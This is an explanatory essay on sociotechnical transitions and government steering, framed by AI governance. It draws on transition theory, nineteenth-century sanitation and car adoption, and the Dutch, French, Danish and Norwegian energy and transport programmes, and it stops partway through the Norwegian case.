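# Can governments steer a fast AI transition? The evidence from sociotechnical transitions

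## What is a sociotechnical transition, and what would it mean to steer one?

A sociotechnical system is the set of technologies, firms, rules, infrastructure, skills and habits that together meet a social need such as mobility, electricity or sanitation. A sociotechnical transition is the replacement of one such system by another. Innovation scholars began to study transitions as a distinct subject in the 1990s, and much of their early evidence came from historical cases, such as steamships displacing sailing ships, cars displacing horse-drawn carriages, and electric motors displacing steam engines in factories. Most of the field has since turned to climate change. Governments that want to stop using fossil energy within a few decades need to know whether they can deliberately bring about a kind of change that was mostly unplanned in the past.

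A driver who replaces a petrol car with a newer model adopts a product, and nothing around the car has to change. But the car works only because much else is in place. *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions* (Sorrell, 2017) points to suppliers and repair garages, oil wells, refineries, pipelines and fuel stations, the road network and the highway code, decades of engineering skill, and the daily routines of millions of people. There are also driving licences and insurance, and shops and offices that only drivers can reach. To move a whole country from petrol to battery power, people have to change many of these things together. Charging points have to replace fuel pumps, a battery industry has to grow while engine suppliers shrink, and drivers have to get used to a shorter range. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) does not count a new technology that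 disrupts only one industry as a system change. A transition also alters what users do, what policies require and what the technology means to people.

The same interdependence makes a system hard to leave, which is called lock-in. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (2026), a survey chapter, sorts the causes into techno-economic, social and political ones. Firms have sunk money into plants, and long experience and large-scale production have made the old technology cheap and good. Engineers and managers follow routines that blind them to alternatives, and users have arranged their lives around the old technology. Regulations often favour incumbents (the firms, ministries and professions whose position depends on the existing system), who lobby to keep that advantage. Sorrell notes that even an apparently inferior technology can win if it gets an early lead, because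 growing sales lower its cost, experience improves it, and other firms start to build goods and services around it.

### Niche, regime and landscape

Societies do sometimes leave these systems, hard as that is, and the usual explanation is the multi-level perspective. The Dutch scholars Arie Rip and René Kemp sketched it in the 1990s, and Frank Geels worked it out more fully in 2002.

The central level of the multi-level perspective is the regime: the established rules, routines and interests that keep an existing system stable. Geels and Schot count as rules not only standards and laws, but also expectations about how someone in a given role should behave and shared beliefs about which problems are worth solving. An engineer trained on combustion engines will tend to look for a better combustion engine, even if no one has forbidden the alternatives.

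Niches, the level below the regime, are protected spaces such as subsidised markets or pilots where a new technology can develop before it can compete. Hodson and Marvin (2006), in *Managing Technological Transitions*, mention early electricity, which was first used at world fairs and in theatres, where excitement mattered more than commercial sense. The landscape is the wider set of conditions around both levels that actors in the system cannot change quickly. Geels and Schot include a climate that barely changes, a long trend such as Germany's industrialisation in the late nineteenth century, and a sudden war or jump in the oil price, which are grouped together only because actors can do little about them in the short run.

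A transition happens when developments at the three levels line up. In a niche, a new technology gets better and cheaper and gains powerful backers. Meanwhile, a change in the landscape puts pressure on the regime, and tensions build that incumbents cannot resolve with small adjustments. The regime loosens for a while, and a niche technology that is ready can break into mainstream markets. Pressure alone does not settle the outcome, because people have to notice and interpret it before it affects what they do.

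The framework divides this process into four phases:

- **Experimentation.** Entrepreneurs, activists and other outsiders try radical designs in small niches, while incumbents go on improving the existing system in predictable steps.
- **Stabilisation.** The innovation gains a foothold in one or more small markets, which brings in money more reliably. Competing versions settle into a dominant design, though it usually still costs more than the old technology.
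- **Diffusion.** The innovation enters mainstream markets and competes head-on. Companies fight over customers, and politicians and lobbies fight over subsidies, taxes and the definition of the problem.
- **Institutionalisation.** The new system replaces the old one and settles into regulations, agencies, professional standards and people's sense of what is normal.

The word "stabilisation" can confuse readers of the Dutch literature. In 2001, Jan Rotmans and colleagues used it for the last phase of a transition. They were early proponents of transition management, a governance model that steers by shared long-term visions, experiments and learning.

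German electricity is the worked example in the 2026 chapter. Renewable sources supplied 3.6% of it in 1990 and 44.6% in 2022. Wind and solar power began in a niche of public research programmes, where they performed poorly and cost a lot. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, a landscape shock, turned public opinion against nuclear power and prompted some citizens, farmers and activists to put up wind turbines. A 1990 law obliged utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price, which made onshore wind profitable. From 1998 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens added fixed payments guaranteed for 20 years. The renewable share rose from 6.6% in 2000 to 15.9% in 2009. Most of the investors were newcomers, and the incumbent utilities produced only 6.5% of renewable electricity in 2010. After 2011 the regime was in trouble because renewables had pushed down wholesale prices and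 the financial crisis had cut demand, reducing the utilities' incomes. E.ON, one of the largest utilities, split in two in 2014. More than half of German electricity still came from other sources in 2022, so the fourth phase was incomplete after more than three decades.

Clean replacement of an old technology by a new one is increasingly seen as the exception. Geels and Schot describe three other pathways. In transformation, incumbents gradually adjust the system themselves. In reconfiguration, they adopt new components that then change the whole design step by step. In de-alignment and re-alignment, the regime falls apart before any successor is ready, and several niche technologies compete until a new system forms around one of them. Maastricht University's *Transformations* describes a stricter usage, in which a change counts as a "transition" only if new actors become dominant, and as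 a "transformation" if the old leaders adapt and stay dominant. The vocabulary is looser outside the field. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) compare how physicists, ecologists and social scientists talk about systemic change, and warn that people often assume such change is abrupt and irreversible when some of it is neither.

### Criticisms of the framework

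Critics have long complained that regimes lack clear boundaries. An "electricity regime" might mean the use of coal as a fuel or the entire chain from power station to socket. A switch from coal to gas is a regime shift under the first definition but a minor change of input under the second. Geels and Schot reply that the analyst must define the object of study before applying the three levels. Sorrell sees a deeper problem. Buses share roads, traffic rules and the oil industry with cars, so it is unclear whether they belong to the car system, and the oil industry itself could count as part of that system or of the landscape. He also notes that one paper lists regulations under the system in one passage and under the regime in another. Later work separates tangible systems from the rules and institutions that govern them, while Sorrell would drop the distinction. A claim that a regime "has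 shifted" therefore means little without knowing how the regime was defined.

The choice of cases matters more for policy. Scholars built the framework on historical case studies, usually of one completed transition at a time, though according to Sorrell most of the research that has since used it looks at emerging niches and how to steer future transitions. Frans Berkhout and colleagues, whose objections Hodson and Marvin summarise, argued that telling a transition in retrospect makes the outcome look inevitable, although very few niche experiments change a regime. Sorrell adds that researchers have applied the framework to everything from steamships to rock 'n' roll, and have tended to extend it when a case did not fit instead of testing it against rival explanations. He compares users of the multi-level perspective, who consider only one framework, with a doctor, who considers several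 possible diseases. Its defenders answer that it is a heuristic device, not a "truth machine", and that it directs attention to the right questions and patterns. That is a fair defence, but the completed transitions behind the framework still cannot show how often governments tried to produce one and failed, and nobody yet knows how the emerging ones will end.

The third complaint concerns power. *The governance of sustainable socio-technical transitions* (Smith, Stirling and Berkhout, 2005) calls for far more attention to who can change a regime. Hodson and Marvin ask whose views go into the "visions" meant to guide a transition, and whose are left out. *Sustainability transitions and the state* (Johnstone and Newell, 2017) argues that the field has neglected the state, even though it advises governments. The reply is that Geels and others have since brought in politics, lobbying, public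 argument and the strategies of incumbent firms, and the German case above has many examples of all four. But Sorrell worries that a framework that keeps absorbing new theories becomes harder to test.

### Steering: speed and direction

Steering is deliberate public action that changes the speed or direction of a transition. *Explorative Transition Governance* (2026) also uses the terms speed and direction. It rejects the idea that anyone can manage or control a transition outright, because civil servants, firms, activists and scientists all influence the transition and it influences them.

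A policy can change the speed of a transition while barely affecting its direction, or the reverse. A purchase subsidy for electric cars mainly makes petrol cars disappear sooner. A city that spends the same money on trams, cycle lanes and car sharing is aiming for a future with fewer private cars. Speed and direction also interfere with each other. According to the 2026 chapter on the multi-level perspective, the green innovations now spreading fast are mostly those that fit into existing systems without an overhaul, such as solar panels and electric vehicles. Innovations that require more from people, such as car sharing and whole-house retrofits, have stayed small. A government in a hurry will therefore be tempted to back the least disruptive innovations, and may settle the direction of the transition without debating it.

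Germany's nuclear policy changed direction without slowing the country's energy transition. The Social Democrat and Green coalition decided to phase out nuclear power by a set date. The government elected in 2009 overturned that decision, then reinstated the phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011, with a target date of 2022. Renewable electricity kept growing throughout.

What a government can achieve by steering a transition depends on the context. Smith, Stirling and Berkhout observe that regimes are always under some pressure but differ in how they respond. They distinguish four contexts by how well actors coordinate the response and whether the money, skills and knowledge for it come from inside or outside the regime.

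| | Resources from inside the regime | Resources from outside the regime |
|---|---|---|
| **High coordination** | *Endogenous renewal*: incumbents plan a response to pressures they perceive, and change tends to be incremental | *Purposive transition*: actors largely outside the regime pursue an intended change that reflects explicit social goals |
| **Low coordination** | *Re-orientation of trajectories*: a shock hits, and incumbents change course using their own resources | *Emergent transformation*: change arises from uncoordinated outside pressures, often through small and new firms |

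A government that works mainly through incumbents should expect something like endogenous renewal. If it wants a larger change, it has to find resources and allies outside the incumbents.

Geels and Schot object to the coordination axis. They argue that nobody plans a transition from the outset, and that every transition becomes coordinated at some point, as different groups' visions and activities converge. On this view, coordination is an outcome to investigate and a poor basis for classifying transitions. The German case supports their argument. The 1990 law passed partly because the government was preoccupied with reunification, and nobody expected major effects. Official targets of 35% renewable electricity by 2020 and 80% by 2050 came some two decades later, when the transition was well under way. If that pattern is typical, the purposive box in the table describes a stage that some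 transitions reach, and steering mostly means intervening in a transition that has already begun.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1994 Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of the country's electricity. Officials regularly have to make decisions based on such forecasts. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. But "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Lock-in makes the technology harder to control. As *Social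 Control of Technological Risks* explains, people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in its continued use grow up around it.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and favoured early action that officials can adapt as evidence comes in. The multi-level perspective suggests that governments can also support several niche technologies at once, which keeps alternatives available while knowledge accumulates. It also suggests that governments can regain influence they have lost, because a landscape shock can reopen a regime that looked settled, as Fukushima did for German nuclear power. But governments can't choose when a shock happens, and they will gain little from it if they haven't prepared an alternative.

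Writers on AI governance now apply the dilemma to AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) applies it to the question of when regulators should act, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that generative AI spread faster than policy and that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment. If AI spreads in years where earlier systems took decades, governments may have very little time between learning enough to act and losing the ability to change much. Past transitions are the obvious place to look for what governments can do in that time.

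## What did governments do when cities moved to sewers and to cars?

Between about 1840 and 1930, in many cities in Europe and North America, sewers and water pipes replaced cesspools and polluted canals, and cars replaced horses. These transitions had no overall plan, unlike later national programmes for renewable energy or electric cars. Governments still shaped both, because they controlled the streets, raised taxes, lent money and wrote the rules.

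### Dutch councils and the cesspool

Dutch towns stored human waste in cesspools that overflowed, or let it run into canals that also supplied drinking water. The main study of their move to sewers is Geels (2006), *The hygienic transition from cesspools to sewer systems (1840-1930)*. Geels and Schot later used the case to illustrate their transformation pathway, with city governments, councils and departments of public works as the incumbents.

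In 1848 a new Dutch constitution made local governments responsible for public health. During the 1850s young doctors known as the hygienists began counting deaths by cause and comparing them with the population of each town. According to *Public health and sanitation*, from a history of Dutch technology, they showed that some areas were much less healthy than others and blamed local governments for the poor sanitation there.

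Dutch councils did little about dirty water for two decades. Officials saw health as a matter for the individual. Only about 15% of the population could vote, and these middle-class voters wanted low taxes. Towns dredged their canals and used steam engines to pump fresh water into them. A few places got piped water in the 1850s, but *Co-evolution of technology and society* (2005), a study of the Dutch water supply, found that other cities kept looking for solutions within the old system. In 1868 a commission found more cholera deaths where people drank surface water and advised the king that the country needed piped water. Two years later only two Dutch towns had waterworks, according to *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024).

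In the 1870s councils tried a cheaper alternative to sewers. More than thirty towns set up pail collection, a municipal service that regularly emptied the barrels households used as toilets. The engineer Charles Liernur invented a more sophisticated system, which used steam pumps to create a vacuum in underground pipes and suck waste into a central reservoir. Amsterdam, Leiden and Dordrecht ran it for years. Towns hoped to earn money by selling the waste as fertiliser. *Public health and sanitation* judges that both methods worked reasonably well, but Geels and Schot say that towns used them on too small a scale to solve the hygiene problem.

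British towns also tried pails, and Black (2008), a history of the British sanitary reforms, explains why they gave up. More than 100 large towns and cities collected waste to sell as manure, but carting was expensive and storage was a nuisance. The chemicals that made the pails hygienic also made the waste less valuable as fertiliser, and farmers had other manure. No large town ever made money from it. Even so, a stopgap that a council adopts because it is cheap can last for decades. In 1911, two-thirds of Manchester's inhabitants still depended on pails, ash-boxes or privy middens.

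After 1880 Dutch towns gradually turned to the water closet connected to a sewer. The Hague built its sewer system in 1893, some forty years after the doctors began their campaign, and Amsterdam followed in 1914. Technology does not explain the delay. Hamburg had built a system of water pipes and sewers in the 1840s, and builders already understood bricks, pipes, pumps and the flow of water. They still had to learn some things, such as the best shape and slope for a sewer, but these added to what they knew without overturning it.

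### Why the councils changed course

Cholera alone cannot explain when The Hague built its sewers. The disease killed about 54,000 people in the Netherlands in the nineteenth century, but sixty years and several epidemics passed between its arrival in 1832 and the building of the sewers. *Dat een ieder zich beijvert zijn zwakke krachten in te spannen* (de Graaf, 2022), a study of cholera in Utrecht, describes city governments that had traditionally acted only once someone reported an epidemic. In 1832, Utrecht's government opened a special hospital, hired doctors, banned fish imports and suspended fairs. It could organise these measures in weeks, but none of them changed where people got their water or put their waste.

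Cities were also growing. In the 1870s and 1880s industry drew workers into slums without sanitary facilities, which made the waste problem much worse. Growth also spread the fixed cost of a network over more households, an effect Geels and Schot do not stress. Drinking-water systems usually have fixed costs about four times their running costs (Zetland and Colenbrander 2018, *Water Civilization*). Earlier in the century, Dutch governments and private investors had both judged piped water too expensive.

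New ideas about disease mattered indirectly. Louis Pasteur's work on micro-organisms gave doctors a causal explanation to go with their statistics, and they allied with engineers who could design alternatives. By the 1890s, townspeople who had once put up with filth saw it as a health danger and a moral stain.

London's sewers show that politicians did not need the right theory to choose roughly the right policy. In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament could barely sit, and before the session closed members rushed through an act to build the sewers. Most of them still believed that bad air caused cholera, and reformers who thought "all smell is disease" wanted to carry the smell away. The doctor John Snow had traced an outbreak in Soho to a water pump in 1854, but officials largely ignored him until after the 1866 epidemic. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacillus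 only in 1883.

Money became easier to find once councils accepted that private firms would not pay to serve everyone. In Zetland and Colenbrander's history of Dutch drinking water, companies sold clean water to customers who could afford it from about 1850, municipalities began to subsidise and regulate it around 1880, and the national government helped extend the supply beyond the cities from about 1910. Nobody planned this sequence. In their account, each reform dealt with the unfairness that people then complained about most, which exposed the next one. British companies also refused to lay pipes for the poor, until municipal authorities bought them out using government loans on easy terms.

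The last possible explanation is democratisation, which Geels and Schot argue gave Dutch city governments a reason to care about working-class living conditions. The order of events fits, but by the 1890s cities were also larger and richer, and people had accepted that germs cause disease. One country's history can't separate these causes. *Co-evolution of technology and society* attributes the breakthrough of piped water to economic, cultural and political changes together.

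### German waterworks

Germany offers a better test because hundreds of its towns built waterworks at different times. In 1876 more than two-thirds of German towns with over 10,000 inhabitants had no waterworks. About twenty years later, almost 90% of cities had them. In *Water, Politics, and Disease*, Gallardo-Albarrán (2024) collected construction dates for 291 cities. Hamburg's waterworks came first, in 1849, and only five more cities built them in the 1850s. After 1870 German cities completed about seven a year.

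Gallardo-Albarrán's global survey allows a comparison between countries. These are the shares of larger towns that had each system:

| | Waterworks, 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | Sewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | – | 95% | – | – | 95% (1911) |
| United States | 49% | 78% | 99% | – | 71% (1909) |
| Germany | 13% | 42% | 70% | 92% | 91% (1904) |
| Netherlands | 6% | 17% | 66% | 91% | 49% (1915) |

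The American sewer figure is probably too low, because its source covers only cities with more than 30,000 people. Dutch waterworks coverage rose from 17% to 91% within twenty years, faster than in Germany over the same period. But the Dutch fell behind on sewers, which only half of their larger towns had by 1915.

A town counts as served from the day its system opened, so all of these figures overstate actual coverage. Berlin finished its waterworks in 1856, but ten years later only 40% of the city's lots had a connection. Görlitz opened its system in 1878 and had connected most houses by the end of the century.

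The German expansion was fast partly because towns copied a design that already worked. English engineers oversaw the construction in Hamburg and Berlin, and nearly every English town of any size had waterworks by about 1880. Each town could also build its own system without waiting for its neighbours or for a national programme. Larger cities tended to build earlier because they had a bigger tax base and more customers to share the cost. Rich cities such as Hamburg and Frankfurt also tended to build earlier because they could afford to borrow.

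Demand came from people with influence. Steelworks and textile finishers needed a large and reliable supply of water, and factory owners gained from a healthy workforce. An earlier study of towns in the Prussian Rhineland found that industrial demand and the median voter's tax bill explained much of the investment in waterworks, while public health problems explained little.

The German evidence also weakens the argument that a wider vote led towns to build these works. Many German towns divided voters into three classes by how much tax they paid, and each class elected a third of the council. In Essen, the head of the Krupp steel family was the only voter in the top class between 1886 and 1894, so he chose a third of the council. Bremen, whose senators served for life, completed its water system in 1873. Towns where the rich received a larger share of income were more likely to build waterworks.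 In England, by contrast, historians associate more spending on such works with a wider electorate. A wider vote may have helped where taxpayers were resisting, but a narrow electorate could act quickly if it wanted the water for itself.

Berlin's council was unwilling to pay for expensive waterworks, so a supervisory agency that answered to the Prussian state bypassed the council and signed a contract with a private consortium. Berlin, Altona and Magdeburg started with private companies, which proved unsatisfactory, and by the first decade of the twentieth century most German waterworks were under public management. Construction was mostly local, and higher levels of government seem to have mattered most when they removed an obstacle, such as a reluctant council in Berlin or a shortage of credit in Britain.

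### Did it take a crisis?

Public action often followed a crisis. Hamburg built its sewer system after a fire destroyed much of the city in 1842, and London built its sewers after the Great Stink of 1858. The link between crisis and action is weaker when less famous cases are included. Gallardo-Albarrán compared how much deaths rose in 77 Prussian cities during the cholera epidemic of 1866 with when each city later built its waterworks. Some cities where deaths rose by more than 75% built soon afterwards, but so did cities where deaths rose much less, and several of the worst-hit cities waited until the 1890s. A separate study of 34 German cities found that mortality in the five years before a city built its waterworks was no different from mortality in the rest of urban Germany.

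The English engineer William Lindley was in charge of rebuilding Hamburg after the disaster, and the reformer Edwin Chadwick published his plan for an integrated network of pipes and sewers the same summer. The city was also a prosperous port that could afford the work. The simplest reading is that a crisis brings forward a decision when a workable plan and the money for it already exist. The Prussian comparison is consistent with this reading but does not prove it, because it has no measure of which cities had plans.

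Acting quickly in a crisis also had drawbacks. Hamburg's new waterworks did not filter the water. Officials drew up plans for filtration as early as 1852, but disputes over technology, water sources and funding could delay such projects for years. The city's elite also had an interest in uninterrupted trade and preferred a theory of disease that made quarantines unnecessary. In 1892 the pipes carried cholera from the river Elbe into people's homes. Neighbouring Altona took its water from the same river but filtered it, and escaped the outbreak.

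### Where the sewage went

Piped water brought smaller health gains than reformers had promised. Gallardo-Albarrán links the opening of waterworks in 99 German cities to about 6% of the fall in the overall death rate between 1877 and 1913, and about 8% of the fall in infant deaths. These are upper limits, because towns usually built sewers afterwards and the estimates may include some of the sewers' benefit. An earlier estimate from a smaller sample attributes at least 21% of the fall in deaths and 25% of the fall in infant deaths to water and sewers together. A council that built waterworks but postponed sewers got much less than half of the combined benefit.

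Sewers often moved the harm elsewhere. Households bought flush toilets for comfort, and the enormous volume of water they used filled the Thames with sewage, causing the Great Stink of 1858. Many cities then built sewers that emptied into a river or the sea, which carried the sewage to people downstream. The Prussian government prohibited towns from pouring untreated sewage into rivers. Britain passed a law against it in 1876, almost two decades after the Great Stink, but officials enforced the law weakly.

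Leiden had gone through all of this much earlier. Van Oosten's *The Dutch Great Stink* compares excavated cesspits and town records from Leiden and nearby Haarlem. In 1463 Leiden's council required every house to have access to a privy and banned drains into the canals. By 1538 the ban had disappeared from the statute book. From the 1580s the town took in thousands of textile workers from the southern Netherlands, and its population grew from about 12,000 in 1577 to 62,000 in the 1660s. Textile entrepreneurs dominated the council and wanted housing for their workers as soon as possible. Landlords wanted to get rid of cesspits because emptying one cost them one to three months' rent every few years. Shortly before 1600 builders began to replace cesspits with brick sewers that ran straight into the canals.

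The fish died, and in 1633 a surveyor told the council that the sewers were the main cause of the pollution. The municipal architect wanted to close them, but by 1642 he seems to have accepted that this would look unreasonable, and he proposed a charge on sewers to pay for better water circulation. The council adopted only a few of his measures. In 1684 it ordered that the mouths of the sewers be kept below the surface, which may have made the water look better.

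Haarlem kept its cesspits for another two centuries. Its main industry was brewing, and the brewers drew water from the canals and watched its quality closely. However, van Oosten found no conclusive evidence that they lobbied specifically against sewers. Brewing declined in the eighteenth century. In the nineteenth, the town welcomed textile factories, and a councillor who owned one dismissed the doctors' warnings, saying the stench was not harmful. Haarlem began filling in its foul canals in 1860.

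Leiden's council had foreseen this harm and banned it more than a century earlier, so the Collingridge dilemma does not explain what happened there. The council let the harm happen because the people who gained from the sewers were council members or landlords, and most of the people who lived with the water were neither.

The networks have also lasted. van Dokkum (2025), in *How Existing Infrastructure and Governance Arrangement Affect the Development of Sustainable Wastewater*, examines how Dutch sewers and the public bodies that manage them conflict with the need for more sustainable waste treatment. By choosing the water closet over dry collection, nineteenth-century councils unintentionally determined what would be easy or difficult to change today.

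### From carriages to cars

American cities relied on horses for transport until the late nineteenth century. By then, the hygiene movement objected to manure in the streets, cities had spread beyond the distances that horses could comfortably cover, and horse-tram companies complained about the cost of keeping thousands of animals. Geels and Schot write that incumbents were losing confidence in the horse-based system before anyone had settled on a replacement.

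Electric trams spread before cars did. In 1890, horses powered 70% of American street railways and electricity 16%. By 1902, the electric share was 97%. The change was this fast because electricity companies backed it and the horse-tram companies wanted it too. Electricity replaced horses on existing routes. City governments contributed mainly by granting companies the right to use the streets.

The safety bicycle of 1885, which had two wheels of equal size, made touring in the countryside popular, and petrol cars later did best in touring. Electric cars sold as taxis and as luxury vehicles for driving through parks. In 1900 Americans bought 4,192 cars, of which only 936 ran on petrol. In 1905 they bought 21,692, of which 18,699 ran on petrol. The Ford Model T of 1908 became the dominant design, and mass production cut its price from $850 to $360 by 1916. Trams began to lose passengers in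 the mid-1920s.

Cyclists also prepared the way for cars politically by campaigning for better roads from the 1880s. In 1893 the federal government set up a small office to study road building, but it provided no serious money until the Federal Aid Road Act of 1916, which offered to share the cost of rural roads with the states. Americans already owned more than three million cars when the act passed. A second act in 1921 concentrated the money on a connected network, and by 1930 there were about 23 million cars. Government road building followed the car's early growth and then made much more of it possible. No federal agency had compared a future built around cars with one built around trams, and as Geels and Schot note, a powerful road lobby had formed by then.

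Governments regulated drivers before they built roads for cars. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901, and New York began to register cars in the same year. Massachusetts and Missouri required licences from 1903. These rules cost little and let the police find out whose car had caused an accident. But many states issued licences without a test, and South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954. Britain began with stricter rules. An 1865 law, written for steam traction engines, required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle and limited its speed to four miles an hour. Parliament lifted these restrictions for light vehicles in 1896 and introduced licences in 1903, but did not require new drivers to take a test until 1935.

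In both transitions, governments were good at building shared networks and setting standards that made the parts work together. They usually had support from businesses and households that expected to use the networks. Limits on harm had fewer organised supporters and often faced strong opponents. In 1923, more than 40,000 Cincinnati residents signed a petition to require a device that would stop cars from going faster than 25 miles an hour in the city. Car dealers and motorists campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. About 31,000 people died on American roads in 1930. Congress did not give the federal government the power to set safety standards for the design of all new cars until 1966.

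## When has a government set out to change an energy or transport system and succeeded?

Sewers and cars spread without an overall plan, but in four later cases a national government announced a goal for its energy or transport system and largely reached it. The Netherlands moved from coal and oil to natural gas in the 1960s, and France built a mostly nuclear electricity supply after 1974. Denmark began cutting its dependence on oil in 1976 and later expanded wind power. Norwegians have almost stopped buying new petrol and diesel cars.

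### Natural gas in the Netherlands

In 1959 drillers found one of the world's largest gas fields near Slochteren, in the Dutch province of Groningen. According to Sovacool's *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016), coal then supplied about 55% of Dutch primary energy (the energy in all the fuels used), oil 43% and gas less than 2%. The government wanted to sell the gas quickly, partly because many people expected nuclear power to make gas worthless. Gas reached 5% of primary energy at the end of 1965, a year after deliveries from Groningen began, and 50% by 1971.

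The main instrument was a monopoly. Loorbach, van der Brugge and Taanman, in *Governance in the energy transition*, describe how the state, its mining company DSM, Shell and Esso (now ExxonMobil) set up a joint company, Gasunie, to sell the gas. They based the price on what customers would have paid for other fuels, although the gas cost far less to produce. The revenue paid for a national pipeline grid, the purchase of the old municipal gasworks, the conversion of household appliances and the closure of coal mines.

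By 1940 about three-quarters of Dutch households were connected to a local network that carried gas made from coal. Natural gas contains about twice as much energy per cubic metre and needs different burners, and one network cannot carry both gases. Fitters therefore had to adapt or replace all of a district's gas cookers and heaters when the district switched to natural gas. Households got a better fuel through pipes they already had, and the gas revenue paid for the conversion.

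Coal was harder to deal with because the state owned the largest mines, in the southern province of Limburg. They still held coal, but cheaper fuels determined when they closed, according to *De liquidatie van de kolenmijnbouw in Limburg*, an article in a Dutch mining journal. In December 1965 the economics minister, Joop den Uyl, announced the first closures. Sovacool describes this as a decision to end all Limburg mining within a decade. But *De laatste gang. Het verdwijnen van de Europese mijnwerker*, a history of Europe's miners, reports that den Uyl named only two mines for early closure, one of them nearly exhausted, and expressly avoided talk of closing them all. The last mine shut on 31 December 1974, according to Canon van Nederland's *Coal and gas*.

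The closure of the coal mines in Dutch Limburg eliminated about 75,000 jobs without a single strike. *Lessons from previous 'Coal Transitions'* (Caldecott, Sartor and Spencer, 2017) compared Limburg with coal closures in five other countries and found it the best managed. The government promised a new job to every miner who wanted one, and the unions largely believed it. DSM, the state mining company, moved into chemicals and gas, retrained miners and kept about a third of its workforce. The government also moved public offices to the region and subsidised new industry. DSM's managers began winding down coal while they still disagreed about its future.

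The national government spent about €11.6 billion in 2017 prices on coal price support and the region's new economy, roughly €155,000 for each job lost. By one estimate, each lasting new job cost €300,000 to €400,000. An early assessment, *Omscholing en wederaanpassing van ex-mijnwerkers*, called the results of retraining very favourable so far, even for older workers. But the closures also eliminated jobs in coal transport and processing, and IISG's *A Just Energy Transition* (2025), a summary of a research project on the period, notes that many workers became unemployed and that the new jobs were "not for everyone". Nobody had budgeted for the harm to people in Groningen, where decades of gas extraction caused earthquakes that damaged tens of thousands of buildings. The state stopped production there in 2023.

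### Nuclear electricity in France

France imported most of its oil, and the 1973 price rise hit it hard. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a programme to generate all the country's electricity from nuclear power. The plan proposed 80 plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. Work on three sites began immediately, and France built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989. The nuclear share of electricity rose from 4% in 1970 to 10% in 1978, almost 40% in 1982 and about three-quarters by 1990.

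The energy scholar Arnulf Grubler, quoted by Sovacool, attributes the speed to decision-making by a few people in central government, stable regulations, and a state-owned utility, EDF, with enough engineers to design the programme and oversee construction itself. EDF also ordered reactors in series from a few standard designs, starting with an American type that French industry built under licence. Once the government had committed to the programme, no local council or rival utility could easily stop it.

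Parliament did not vote on the Messmer plan before construction began. Opponents occupied sites and marched, and a demonstrator died in a clash with police at Creys-Malville in 1977. The government gave towns near the reactors a large new source of tax revenue, but people who objected to nuclear power itself had little to gain from bargaining. After his election in 1981, President François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany that residents had fought for years, but he kept the nuclear programme.

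France's national audit office later put the cost of building the reactors at about €96 billion in 2010 prices. Grubler found that construction cost per unit of capacity rose as the programme went on, although engineers usually expect repetition to make a technology cheaper. Later work with the audit office's data found a smaller rise.

France's nuclear programme replaced one form of dependence with another. EDF promoted electric heating to use its growing output, which made households rely on the reactors. A 2015 law set a target of cutting the nuclear share of electricity to 50% by 2025, but the government postponed the date to 2035 and parliament dropped the target in 2023. Standard designs also meant that many reactors had the same faults. In 2022 EDF had to shut several to check their pipes for corrosion, and French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

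### Heat and wind in Denmark

Denmark suffered from the same oil shock but responded differently. Oil provided almost all of its heating from 1955 to 1974 and fuelled 90% of its electricity production in 1976. That year's energy plan aimed to reduce oil dependence to 20% and supply two-thirds of the country's heat through shared networks by 2002. This meant replacing or converting some 800,000 individual oil boilers.

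The main technology was combined heat and power. An ordinary power station wastes more than half of the energy in its fuel as heat. A combined plant uses that heat to warm water and pipes it to nearby buildings, which is called district heating. The Heat Supply Act of 1979 required public authorities to plan heating area by area, and municipalities could make buildings connect. Combined plants grew from supplying trivial amounts in 1970 to supplying 61% of Danish electricity and 77% of district heating in 2010.

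The fastest part of Denmark's transition, its switch from oil to coal, is less often celebrated. Between 1976 and 1981, Danish power stations went from burning 90% oil to burning 95% coal. The government had set out to move away from oil and succeeded, but electricity became much dirtier. Denmark also considered nuclear power, but parliament rejected it in 1985 after a decade of public argument. The oil shock pushed both France and Denmark to act fast, but it did not determine which energy sources they turned to.

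Wind power grew more slowly, from about 2% of Danish electricity in 1990 to about a fifth in 2010 and more than half in recent years. Nielsen and Pedersen (2013), in *Hvordan kan staten fremme innovation, der fører til bæredygtige energisystemer*, attribute the progress to ordinary policy instruments: funding for research and demonstration, energy taxes, regulation, and a requirement that power companies buy wind electricity at fixed prices. A broad range of parties agreed on most of the big decisions. By 2010 renewables of all kinds covered 22.2% of Danish energy consumption, and energy technology made up 10–12% of the country's goods exports.

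Support was not always steady. A centre-right government elected in 2001 wanted cheaper, more market-driven policy and ended the duty to buy at fixed prices. The country added hardly any wind capacity between 2004 and 2008. A cross-party agreement for 2008–2011 then raised payments for new turbines, introduced compensation for people living near them and arranged for new wind farms at sea.

Danish consumers paid for much of this through energy taxes and a surcharge on electricity bills. The 2008 agreement also doubled the annual budget for energy research to 1 billion kroner by 2010. Oil dealers lost customers, and households lost some choice about how to heat their homes. Nielsen and Pedersen do not consider the transition complete. Danish policy did little about transport, which produced 30% of the country's carbon dioxide, or about how much energy people used in daily life.

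### Electric cars in Norway

Norway taxes new cars heavily, so tax exemptions gave its government an unusually strong way to promote electric cars. It began exempting them from the purchase tax in 1990 and from the 25% value-added tax (VAT) in 2001. Their drivers could also use toll roads and municipal parking for free and drive in bus lanes. One early aim was to help Norwegian manufacturers such as Think, which went bankrupt in 2011. In 2017 parliament set a goal that all new cars should be emission-free by 2025.

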